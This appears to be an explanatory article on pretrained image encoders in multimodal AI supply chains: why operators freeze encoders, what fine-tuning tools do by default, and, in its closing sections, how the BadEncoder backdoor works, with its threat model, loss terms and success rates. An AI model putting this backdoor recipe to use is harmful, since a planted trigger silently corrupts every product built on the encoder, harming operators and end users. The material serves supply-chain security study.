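# Pretrained encoders in the model supply chain: what downstream operators leave unchanged and unchecked

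## The parts of a pretrained model and how they reach an operator

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an image, a passage of text or a sound recording into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that other software can use. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, so a second, much smaller network can learn to name traffic signs from the embeddings alone, with few labelled examples. Companies and research groups train encoders on very large datasets, often hundreds of millions of images or more, and publish the trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as one or more files called a checkpoint. The publisher is whoever releases the checkpoint, and an operator is another organisation that downloads it, adds the parts its own product needs and runs the combined system.

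Liu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* that many developers of image-language models freeze the encoder because they fear making it worse. They keep its published weights unchanged while they train other parts, so any fault in the published file, accidental or planted, passes into every product built on it.

### From an image to an answer

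The parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open assistant from 2023 that answers questions about images, are easy to see because its developers published them separately. When a user sends it a photograph of a road and asks which sign is in view, the answer depends on six things. The file names below come from a converted copy, *llava-1.5-7b-hf*, from Hugging Face, a company that runs a public hosting site for models and maintains software for loading them.

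| Part | What it does | Approximate size | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing settings | Fix the size and colour scale of the image | 505 bytes | preprocessor_config.json |
| Image encoder (CLIP, from OpenAI) | Turns the image into vectors | 0.3 billion weights, 0.6 GB | inside three .safetensors files |
| Connector | Translates those vectors for the language model | 21 million weights, 42 MB | inside the same three files |
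| Language model (Vicuna-7B) | Reads the question and the image, writes the answer | 6.7 billion weights, 13.5 GB | inside the same three files |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into numbered units | about 4 MB | tokenizer.json, tokenizer.model and smaller files |
| Chat template | Arranges the conversation as one text | 701 bytes | chat_template.json |

The preprocessing settings come first. They specify how software crops or resizes a photograph and rescales its pixel values, because an encoder works properly only on images numerically similar to those it was trained on. Hugging Face's *Image processors* documents these settings, which are distributed with each model. If they are wrong, the model still runs, but on images unlike its training images.

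LLaVA's encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches (24 × 24) of 14 by 14 pixels each. It produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. A simple classifier usually takes one vector for the whole image, but an assistant that has to read small print or count objects needs the finer detail in the patch vectors. As Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the encoder determines what visual information the language model gets.

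The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each unit of text. The connector converts the encoder's vectors to that form. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes, the connector was a single matrix W that multiplied the encoder vectors Z to produce language-model vectors H, so H = W·Z. For version 1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better answers. The first layer has 1,024 × 4,096 weights and the second has 4,096 × 4,096, for a total of about 21 million. At two bytes each, they take up 42 MB, which matches the size of the connector file in the developers' Hugging Face repository, *llava-v1.5-7b*.

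Some connectors are larger. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), MOSS-VL, a model from August 2026, passes visual information to its language model through 12 extra layers with 2.3 billion weights, compared with 0.8 billion in its encoder and projection module combined.

Meanwhile, the tokenizer splits the user's question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's configuration file *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json* sets the vocabulary at 32,064 entries and makes number 32,000 a placeholder for the image. The software replaces the placeholder with the translated patch vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in the newer Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings, and the model then attends to image and text together as it writes.

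The chat template is the least conspicuous part. Users see a conversation with turns, but a language model reads one long sequence of tokens, so the template inserts markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that these markers differ between models, even between models that two teams fine-tuned from the same base. The template is a short text file that operators can open, and Hugging Face invites them to edit it. Anyone who edits it changes what the model reads without changing the weights. The template also has no fixed location. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a guide to importing models into Amazon's cloud, allows it to be in any of three files.

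### Training an encoder, and adapting it

Encoders learn mostly from unlabelled data. In contrastive learning on images alone, the training software makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping or blurring it. It then adjusts the encoder's weights so that the two versions get similar vectors and different images get dissimilar ones. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. A second encoder processes the text, and training makes each image's vector more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts in the batch. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes both methods in full.

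An operator can adapt a pretrained encoder in several ways, which differ in how many of the published weights they change. One way is to freeze the encoder's weights and train only a head, which is a small classifier. The operator runs its labelled photographs through the encoder once, keeps the embeddings and trains the head on them. If an embedding has 1,024 numbers and there are 40 kinds of traffic sign, a one-layer head has 41,000 weights, compared with about 300 million in the encoder. With CLIP, the operator may not need to train anything, because it can compare an image's embedding with the text embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign" and choose the closest.

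LLaVA's developers did somewhat more. They first trained the connector alone on 558,000 image-text pairs and then the connector and the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers, about 26 hours of work in all on eight A100 processors. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. The recipe is still in use: in October 2026 Yang and colleagues applied the same two stages to 70 published encoders and three language models, which gave 210 assistants, and trained the encoder in none of them. (They wanted to predict which encoder would suit which language model, so keeping it fixed also made for a clean comparison.)

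Low-rank adapters change the computation deeper inside the model without changing the published weights. The operator adds two thin matrices, A and B, beside a large weight matrix W and trains only A and B, so that the model computes with W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 64 (the width of the thin side), training adjusts about 0.5 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. *VITAL* (2026) describes a medical assistant built on Qwen3-VL-8B in which 576 million encoder weights and 7.57 billion language-model weights stay frozen, and the adapters add 175 million. The developers also trained 1.75 billion weights in auxiliary modules, which they discard before the assistant goes into use.

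Full fine-tuning updates the weights in every part of the model, including the encoder. It takes far more data and computing, and the teams that do it often publish models themselves. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) started from the official checkpoints of Google's SigLIP-2 encoder and trained them further on images of varying size. The team then trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, and after that all parts together on about two trillion more. An operator who downloads Qwen3-VL and freezes its encoder therefore keeps the weights the Qwen Team trained, which differ from Google's.

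### From trainer to end user

In the simplest case, a checkpoint goes from its original trainer to a hosting site and then to an operator, whose end users see only the finished product. Usually more parties are involved. For example, OpenAI trained CLIP, and LLaVA's developers built on it and uploaded their model to Hugging Face, where the main weight files total 13.52 GB. A converted copy of the model is about 0.6 GB larger, which is roughly the size of the CLIP encoder at two bytes per weight. The developers probably left the encoder out of their upload and had the loading code fetch it from OpenAI's repository. The configuration file of a later LLaVA model supports this, since it lists the encoder by its Hugging Face address, "openai/clip-vit-large-patch14-336". But the same file also sets a learning rate for the encoder, which suggests that the developers continued training it. A parent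 model's name in a configuration file is therefore poor evidence that the weights are still the parent's.

People have good reasons to convert models. The original LLaVA files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file, whereas the converted copy uses safetensors, which holds only numbers. Amazon's import guide calls for safetensors, so an operator with a pickle checkpoint must convert the files or find somebody who has. Other people shrink models. One user's copy on Hugging Face is quantized, storing LLaVA's weights at four bits each, and its configuration lists the converted copy as its source. Republishers upload a model again under their own account. TitanML's *llava-1.5-7b-hf* has the same name as the converted copy and nearly the same small files, though the chat template is listed at 700 bytes in one and 701 in the other. The difference is probably harmless,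 but an operator would have to open both files to find out.

Developers also reuse encoders from each other's models. MOSS-VL's developers initialised its encoder from Qwen3-VL's, so it is two steps removed from SigLIP-2. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that its model for locating objects in images has about 4.8 billion weights, including a 401-million-weight encoder from Kimi K3. An encoder can also influence a model that does not contain it. The VITAL team used a frozen medical encoder from Google to compute the visual targets for training, then shipped the assistant without it.

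The parts may also come from different publishers. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this for PandaGPT, an assistant that takes several kinds of input. Developers download the connector from one source and get the encoder and the language model from their official sources.

### Backdoors, hashes and threat models

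A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of a photograph or a change in the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Without the trigger, the model works normally. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. If the attacker chose the label "stop sign" and the model gives it to 950 of 1,000 triggered photographs of other signs, the rate is 95%. Researchers also report accuracy on ordinary inputs, because operators would soon notice a backdoor that made the product visibly worse. Ordinary quality tests are a weak check for backdoors, since an operator's test photographs will hardly ever contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

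An operator can check whether a file has changed by computing its hash, a short string that a standard algorithm derives from every byte of the file. Changing one byte changes the hash, and it is infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash. If the hash of a download matches that of a reference copy from a source the operator trusts, the two files are identical. The match does not show whether the reference copy itself was sound. A mismatch does not prove tampering either, because converting a file from pickle to safetensors changes its hash even when every weight stays the same.

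The value of such a check depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can change and what they want. Jia and colleagues consider two attackers: the encoder's own trainer, who plants a backdoor before release, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Both have some unlabelled images and a few examples of the class they want the model to predict, but they cannot see the operator's training data or interfere with the training. They want inputs containing a trigger to produce a chosen answer in downstream systems, without affecting ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's main condition is that the operator takes the encoder from an untrusted source.

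Wang and colleagues instead assume that the attacker compromises the connector, while the encoder and the language model are clean and come from official sources. Even a perfect inspection of the encoder would therefore find nothing.

People who build, secure and study these systems disagree about what should justify trust in an encoder that the operator leaves unchanged. Some rely on engineering practice, which is to take a well-known encoder from an established laboratory, freeze it, and test the finished product thoroughly on the data it will process. Others want proof of origin. They argue that a familiar name on a hosting site establishes very little, and that an operator should be able to use hashes and cryptographic signatures on them to verify who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. Operators who checked would be protected from Jia and colleagues' republisher, but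 not from their dishonest trainer, whose signature would be genuine. That gap is the reason for testing the weights themselves, wherever they came from, but this approach depends on whether any test can find a backdoor when the tester knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim.

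## Why operators leave the encoder unchanged

Operators freeze an encoder because it already works, and because changing it is expensive and might make it worse. They seldom have security in mind. *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* (2024), for example, trains a model to look at a phone's screen, read an instruction and choose the next action. It starts from Qwen-VL, an assistant that could already interpret images, and freezes everything except the language model because the encoder and connector were "already pretrained to produce useful inputs to the language model".

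The encoder learned from hundreds of millions of images, and the operator may have a few thousand. Without evidence that training on those few thousand would improve the encoder, engineers in this position consider it sensible to leave it alone and spend their effort on the new parts.

### What it costs to train 304 million weights

Suppose an operator wants to use the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, which has about 304 million weights, to sort photographs into ten classes. A common memory allowance for training with Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights, is 16 bytes per weight: two each for the weight and its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages. At that rate, training the whole encoder takes about 4.9 GB. Training only a ten-class head on the encoder's embeddings of 1,024 numbers takes 164 kB, since the head has 1,024 × 10 weights and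 ten offsets. The frozen encoder still has to be in memory to run, but at two bytes per weight it needs only 0.6 GB.

Neither figure includes activations, the intermediate results that training software keeps for every image in a batch to calculate the gradients. Activations can take more memory than the weights. If the encoder is frozen, the software can discard the encoder's activations as it goes, because it doesn't have to pass gradients back through the encoder.

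Because a frozen encoder's embeddings never change, the operator can also store and reuse them in every round of training. At two bytes per number, an embedding takes up 2 kB, and 100,000 photographs need about 205 MB. A laptop can manage fifty rounds of training on a file this small, whereas fine-tuning would send every photograph through 304 million weights fifty times. The drawback is that a stored embedding represents only one copy of a photograph, while developers often train on randomly cropped or recoloured copies so that the model learns to ignore such differences.

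Operators gain much less from freezing the encoder in an assistant, because the language model is so much larger. Training LLaVA's 6.7 billion language-model weights takes about 107 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, and training the encoder too would add less than 5%. Storing embeddings is also less attractive, since the 576 patch vectors for one photograph take up 1.2 MB, more than many compressed photographs.

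Operators who train only adapters save more by freezing the encoder. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on selecting training data for assistants, describes a LLaVA set-up with adapters of rank 128 in all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Vicuna-7B. These adapters have roughly 320 million trainable weights, so training the full encoder too would nearly double the memory needed for trainable weights, gradients and running averages. These savings are therefore a good explanation for a frozen encoder in a classifier or a lightly adapted assistant, but a poor one when a team trains an entire language model, as LLaVA's developers did.

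Training an encoder from scratch is far more expensive than changing an existing one. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) describes the growing cost as what pushes most users towards third-party encoders of uncertain provenance. The operator's budget thus determines where the encoder comes from, and often whether anyone changes it afterwards.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Theory and experiment give some basis for the fear Liu and Zhang attribute to developers, that training an encoder further will make it worse. A network trained on a new task loses some of what it learned before, an effect researchers often call catastrophic forgetting. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists protection against this forgetting among the main advantages of training only a head, along with needing little data and computing power.

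The most detailed account is *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, the training of a one-layer head on a frozen encoder. It reports accuracy both in distribution, on new examples of the same kind as the training data, and out of distribution, on examples of a different kind. Operators routinely face the second case after release. A road-sign classifier trained on photographs from one country may have to work in another, and in weather that the photographs don't show.

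Their theory uses a simplified model in which the encoder is a matrix B, the head is a vector v and the prediction for an input x is vᵀBx. If X holds the training inputs, one per row, each training update to B is a product ending in X, so the rows of the update are combinations of the training inputs. B therefore stays the same in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. Fine-tuning changes how the encoder represents inputs similar to the training data but not how it represents other inputs, and the same head has to work for both.

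A small example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained encoder computes x₁ + x₂, so the head only needs to multiply that sum by 2. In all the operator's training examples, x₂ happens to be zero.

If the operator trains only the head, the head learns to multiply by 2, and the model is right for every input. If the operator trains both parts and the head starts at zero, the head and the encoder's weight on x₁ grow together until their product is 2. With very small training steps, the head ends at about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.60. The weight on x₂ is still 1, because no training example affected it. The model fits the training data perfectly, but it multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

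Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with two linear layers. When the pretrained features are good and the new inputs extend beyond the span of the training data, fine-tuning from a random head leaves an out-of-distribution error that stays above zero throughout training, so stopping early cannot eliminate it. The guaranteed minimum error grows as the starting head gets further from the best one. They checked this on real networks by choosing the stopping point and learning rate that gave the best out-of-distribution results, which an operator could not normally do. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

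The main experiments covered six training sets and ten out-of-distribution test sets. They also included a two-step method that trains the head first and then fine-tunes the whole model. The table gives the average accuracies and the accuracy on a few individual tests, in percent.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, in distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
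| Average, out of distribution | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Satellite images of North America (also the training region) | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, same training | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Photographs, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of the training set | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Head-only training beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. It lost on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to closely resemble the training data. Most of its seven-point average advantage comes from three sets, where the gap was 18 to 24 points. On the other five sets where it won, the gain was 2.5 to 6 points, which is useful but would not decide the choice for an operator who could gain as much under familiar conditions by fine-tuning.

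The experiments also support the explanation, though less strongly. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. As the theory predicts, the in-distribution embeddings moved further, by about 13%. The two-step method moved both by about a twentieth as much.

Small datasets, which people often blame for the danger of fine-tuning, are only part of the cause. *FACT* (2026) uses the distortion argument to advise against training all the weights when fine-tuning on a limited number of examples selected for labelling. But the training sets in the 2022 experiments ranged from about 20,000 examples to more than a million. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which fine-tuning won in distribution on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples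 per class. An operator who has a few hundred labelled images per class and expects every future image to resemble them faces little risk from fine-tuning.

The best results in the table belong to a method that does train the encoder, after giving it a sensible head to work with. The evidence that supporters of freezing cite most therefore favours careful fine-tuning over freezing, if an operator can afford it. (It also leaves the weights much closer to the published ones than ordinary fine-tuning does, which matters for whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor.)

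Later work has not agreed on how to fine-tune carefully. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) accepts that full fine-tuning distorts features and that a frozen encoder cannot learn new ones. It proposes training the inner layers more slowly than the outer ones. In its experiments, on small networks of a kind that can be analysed mathematically, training the head first still distorted features about as much as full fine-tuning did, enough to reduce accuracy. One reason is that training a head on frozen features does not give it the best starting weights for fine-tuning, even with unlimited data. An operator choosing between these recipes would have to test both on its own data. Freezing the encoder avoids that choice, which probably explains some of its popularity.

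### Where frozen features fall short

Kumar and colleagues studied cases where the data that arrives later differs from the operator's training data. Freezing helps in those cases because it preserves features that fine-tuning on the operator's own data would have distorted. But if the publisher's data doesn't match the operator's task, the frozen features may be wrong from the start, and no head can recover information that the encoder has discarded.

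*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) examines that mismatch by training heads on vectors from different depths of image encoders. The final layers did worse as the task moved away from the pretraining data, while the intermediate layers declined less. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) followed up by testing an encoder of 86 million weights before and after fine-tuning. It ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning as a rough measure of mismatch, from 99.15% on photographs of flowers to 89.58% on the Speckle Noise set. The final layer was a good choice for familiar kinds of image, but earlier layers were increasingly useful further down the ranking.

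An operator can recover some accuracy by taking the embedding from an earlier layer, without changing any weights. Assistant developers already do a mild version of this. The LLaVA set-up in *OnceSelect* uses vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer.

An unchanged encoder may not be enough in specialised fields. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compares several ways of adapting a pretrained model. It finds that linear probing, which keeps the encoder frozen, needs the fewest resources but is the least accurate, with an AUC of 59.5%. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and this one did only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50%. The review recommends training some or all of the encoder for demanding tasks such as outlining fine tumour boundaries or detecting rare diseases.

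*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising critical infrastructure in satellite images, gives a similar result. It tests models with all the training labels and with 30% of them. Models that trained only the head and kept the encoder frozen scored low in both conditions. They lost between 5% and 18% of their score when labels were reduced, compared with 27% for fine-tuned models, but the best model on the reduced labels still had a fine-tuned encoder.

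The accuracy argument for leaving the encoder unchanged is strong for an operator whose images resemble the publisher's training images and whose working conditions will vary. An operator with unusual images, enough labels and stable conditions should probably train the encoder.

### One encoder, many uses

Large organisations can also save storage and computation by sharing one frozen encoder across products, a reason to freeze that does not depend on any one product's accuracy. A company that runs five classifiers on the same photographs with a shared frozen encoder stores 0.6 GB of encoder weights and five heads of about 20 kB each, and runs the encoder once per photograph. With five fine-tuned encoders, it stores 3 GB and runs an encoder five times per photograph. Adding a sixth classifier to the shared encoder requires only another small head, rather than another full encoder.

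Prompt learning takes sharing further. The operator trains a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, which the software adds to every image before the encoder or other pretrained model processes it. The operator can then switch tasks by changing the border, without changing the model's weights. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) values the method because one frozen model can serve many tasks. It names Landing AI and Amazon as commercial users and considers the method's accuracy competitive. Ding and colleagues disagree that the accuracy is competitive, so they rank prompt learning below training a head.

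The encoder is harder to change when it is used for search. An image search service computes an embedding for every picture in its collection and stores these vectors in an index. It then embeds each user's query and looks for the nearest stored vectors. Fine-tuning the encoder gives the same picture a different vector, so new queries no longer match the old index reliably. For 100 million pictures, the stored vectors take up about 205 GB at 1,024 numbers each, and rebuilding them at 1,000 pictures a second takes 28 hours. The computing is affordable, but it is harder to switch every query, every stored vector and any other product that reads the index at the same moment.

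Testing creates the same kind of dependence. An operator that retrains the shared encoder has to repeat its tests for every task, whereas retraining the head for one task leaves the other tasks' results valid, because nothing they rely on has changed. A laboratory that has compared a cell classifier with its pathologists' judgement case by case will want a substantial improvement before repeating the comparison.

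Some operators cannot change the encoder because they can only use it through an API. Ding and colleagues name Clarifai and OpenAI among the companies that provide encoders this way. The customer sends data, receives vectors and trains its own head on them. The provider keeps the weights private, which protects its intellectual property but means the customer cannot fine-tune the encoder or hash its files. The customer therefore depends on the provider for the encoder's quality and for any assurance that the encoder has not changed.

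These operational reasons seem to be the most durable ones for freezing the encoder. Cheaper hardware would weaken the cost argument and a better training recipe would weaken the accuracy argument, but operators who changed the encoder would still have to rebuild their indexes and repeat their validation studies.

### Frozen encoders in practice

Assistants from 2023 made the practice familiar. *Visual Instruction Tuning* compares the first stage of LLaVA's training, in which only the connector changes, to training a "visual tokenizer" that suits the language model. The developers thus treated the encoder as fixed and trained the rest of the system to use its output. According to Liu and Zhang, MiniGPT, an assistant from the same period, used a different encoder, EVA ViT-G/14, in the same way.

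Developers at the time were more concerned with whether to train the language model. *VILA* (2023) compared training only the connector with training the language model as well, and concluded that updating the language model was essential. Its developers suspected that training the connector alone matched images and text only superficially, whereas a trained language model could combine the two in its deeper layers. A team that accepted this had reason to put a limited training budget into the language model.

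Researchers also freeze encoders when comparing them. *Let ViT Speak* (2026), which introduces a new way to train encoders, puts its own encoder and several rivals into the same assistant design. It freezes each encoder and trains the language model on more than three million examples. Fine-tuning the encoders would have made it harder to tell how much of the result was due to their original training. The comparison is fair, but the published scores measure how an encoder performs when frozen, so an operator who intends to fine-tune has less evidence to go on.

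Freezing the encoder is attractive in pathology because expert labels are scarce. One common task is recognising mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count when they assess a tumour. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) describes the head as a single matrix W in y = Wz, where z is the embedding and y holds the class scores. The paper calls this method especially valuable when labels are few, because only W is trained. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis* (2025) tests heads on seven frozen pathology encoders, then tests the same encoders with low-rank adapters.

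Adapters of this kind blur the distinction between a frozen encoder and a trained one. They change the embeddings, sometimes substantially, so the encoder no longer behaves like the released version. An operator could still compare the original weight file with a reference copy, but this would not check the adapters.

Training the encoder seems likely to help with robot control, because a robot has to locate objects precisely and CLIP learned from captions, which seldom give positions. But even here, not every operator trains it. *LLaRA* (2024) adapted a finished LLaVA model to control a robot by training the language model and the connector on instructions about robot tasks, and left the encoder unchanged.

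The clearest exceptions are developers such as the Qwen Team, which have far more data than any ordinary operator and train the encoder along with the rest of the model. With that much varied data, they are much less likely to overfit the encoder to a narrow set of examples, and training it adds little to the compute needed to train the language model.

Large developers now train their encoders before release, but operators can still freeze them afterwards. The same team can be both operator and publisher, as LLaVA's developers were when they downloaded CLIP from OpenAI and then released LLaVA.

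### What the fine-tuning tools do by default

Most operators use a published training tool and change only the settings they know about, so the tool's default often determines whether the encoder is changed.

LlamaFactory is a widely used tool for fine-tuning language models. Its *Arguments* lists separate settings for freezing the vision encoder and the connector, both on by default. The default training method is low-rank adapters of rank 8, so an operator who keeps the defaults trains only adapters in the language model. Choosing "full" fine-tuning leaves both freeze settings on, so the encoder stays frozen unless the operator also turns off its setting.

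Unsloth, a tool designed to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning, has the opposite default. Unsloth's *vision fine tuning* lets operators choose whether to train the vision layers, the language layers and particular kinds of matrix within them, and all are selected by default. The function in its example adds adapters, which change the encoder's behaviour without changing its published weights.

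The case of ms-swift, a training tool from the ModelScope community, is less simple. The older version 2 had a setting to freeze the vision encoder during full fine-tuning, which was off by default, according to SWIFT's *Command Line Arguments*. The current documentation, ms-swift's *Command Line Parameters*, lists low-rank adapters as the default method for ordinary training and full fine-tuning as the default in Megatron-SWIFT, the variant for large-scale training. ms-swift also offers a hybrid that reverses the usual arrangement by using adapters in the language model and fully training the encoder and connector.

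Training described as "full-parameter" can still leave the encoder unchanged. An example script in ms-swift's *Multimodal Model* documentation trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to convert 5,000 images of handwritten formulas into LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. The documentation presents this as full-parameter training, but the script freezes the encoder and the connector and trains only the language model. Unsloth lists a notebook for the same task with a model from the same family, and its default settings would train the vision layers too. Two operators with the same task could therefore end up with different encoders, one unchanged and one adapted, without either having considered the choice. The example's settings are not necessarily ms-swift's defaults, so anyone who uses ms-swift should set the freeze option explicitly.

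These defaults are evidence of what toolmakers expect to work, but not of how many operators keep them. They also make an operator's own description of its method unreliable. An operator can say "We fine-tuned the model" about a run that changed none of the encoder's weights, and only the training configuration will show whether the run updated the encoder.

### Which parts change in adaptation

The table shows what usually happens to each component when an operator adapts a published model, though individual projects will differ.

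| Component | Does the operator usually alter it? | Common variations |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing settings | Seldom, apart from limits on image size | Tools may apply their own limit; LlamaFactory allows 768 × 768 pixels by default |
| Image encoder | Seldom | Unsloth adds adapters by default; operators with unusual images and enough labels may train it in full |
| Connector | When building an assistant, yes; when adapting a finished one, it varies | *LLaRA* trained it; the phone assistant based on Qwen-VL did not |
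| Language model | Yes, most often through adapters | Some teams train all its weights |
| Tokenizer | Seldom | Some operators add a few special tokens for a new task |
| Chat template | Sometimes | ms-swift selects a template to match the model unless the operator names another |
| Classifier head | Yes; the operator usually trains it from the beginning | Assistants have none, and CLIP can classify without one |

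## How one compromised encoder affects every system built on it

Sharing one frozen encoder across products saves storage and keeps old test results valid, but it lets a single fault reach all of those products. Security researchers treat a reused encoder as a shared point of failure. If a company runs five classifiers on one encoder, an attacker can compromise all five by altering only the encoder, and engineers who inspect the classifier heads will find nothing wrong with them.

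Jia and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale in 2021 with an attack called BadEncoder. They altered one encoder to respond to three triggers, each meant for a different task, and then trained an ordinary classifier on top of it for each task. The traffic-sign classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer on 93% of images containing its trigger, and the classifiers for house numbers and everyday objects did so on 100%. Accuracy on images without triggers fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, so all three classifiers would have passed a routine quality test.

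### What the attacker has to know

Jia and colleagues consider two attackers, a dishonest trainer and a republisher who alters a clean copy. The trainer can reuse the pretraining data, while the republisher may have to use whatever images they can find. This puts the republisher at a disadvantage, but not a large one. When the team carried out the attack with 10,000 photographs of food, which looked nothing like the encoder's training images, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 98.2% on everyday objects, from 98.2% to 93.3% on traffic signs and from 98.3% to 84.8% on house numbers.

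Neither attacker needs access to the operator's data or training, but both must choose a task and a class in advance, so they have to guess what operators will use the encoder for. For a class such as stop signs, they can find the example pictures they need with an internet search. An earlier attack on transfer learning, by Yao and colleagues, required a large labelled dataset from the operator's kind of task. Jia and colleagues found that even with such data, it was less effective than their own attack.

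An operator can therefore guard its own data and training servers perfectly and still release a product with a backdoor, if it built that product on the altered encoder. Jia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could republish one on GitHub, but they did not test whether anyone would download it.

### The three terms of BadEncoder's objective

The attacker starts from a clean encoder f and trains it further to get an altered encoder f′. Let r be the reference image, a picture of the class the attacker wants, and let x be any ordinary image in the attacker's collection. The same image with the trigger added is x ⊕ e. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With one task and one reference image, the attacker minimises

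L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the terms. The table gives each term, averaged over the attacker's images where x appears, and what happened when Jia and colleagues left it out.

| Term | Formula | Purpose | Attack success without it | Ordinary accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | −s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) | Move triggered images close to the reference image | 9.5% | 76.5% |
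| L₁ | −s(f′(r), f(r)) | Keep the reference image's old embedding | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| L₂ | −s(f′(x), f(x)) | Keep the old embeddings of ordinary images | 9.1% | 50.1% |

With all three terms, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images, and ordinary accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.1% for the clean encoder. Removing L₂ (last row) weakens the attack, even though the purpose of that term is to keep the product working normally. Without it, the classifier becomes so inaccurate that it misclassifies the reference image and assigns the triggered images to the same wrong class.

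### Why an honestly trained head inherits the backdoor

Suppose an operator trains a one-layer head on the altered encoder to recognise stop signs. None of the training photographs contains the trigger, so L₂ keeps their embeddings close to those from the clean encoder, and the head learns much the same boundary as it would have there. L₁ keeps the embedding of the reference image, a picture of a stop sign, similar to those of other stop signs, so the head will probably classify it correctly. The head must then give nearly the same output for any triggered image as for the reference image.

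A triggered image can get the same label as the reference image because a linear head gives similar scores to embeddings that are close together. If the software scales every embedding to length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of √0.04 = 0.2. A linear head computes a score w·z + b from the embedding z and outputs "stop sign" when the score is positive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of two embeddings differ by at most the length of w times the distance between them. If w has length 4, the difference is at most 0.8. When the reference image scores 1.2, every triggered image with a similarity of 0.98 to it scores at least 0.4, so the head classifies the image as a stop sign regardless of what the photograph shows.

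The argument does not depend on how the operator chose its data or how carefully it trained the head. A better head may even help the attacker, because it is more likely to classify the reference image correctly. A similar limit applies to heads with several layers, with the length of w replaced by the fastest rate at which the head's output can change. Jia and colleagues used heads with two hidden layers in their experiments.

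The attack can fail if the operator's classifier misclassifies the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet. The attack's success rate was 99.7% with one picture, but 11.6% and 0.2% with the other two, which the classifier misclassified. With all three pictures together, it was 99.2%. An attacker who cannot see the operator's classifier can therefore reduce the risk of failure by using several pictures.

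### Results on published encoders

Jia and colleagues first attacked encoders they had trained themselves, with success rates between 95.0% and 99.7%. They then altered two published encoders, and the attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on Google's encoder, trained on ImageNet photographs, and at least 99.3% of the time on CLIP. Classifiers trained on the altered CLIP lost at most 0.4 points of ordinary accuracy. When the team used the altered CLIP without training a head, the largest loss was 1.8 points.

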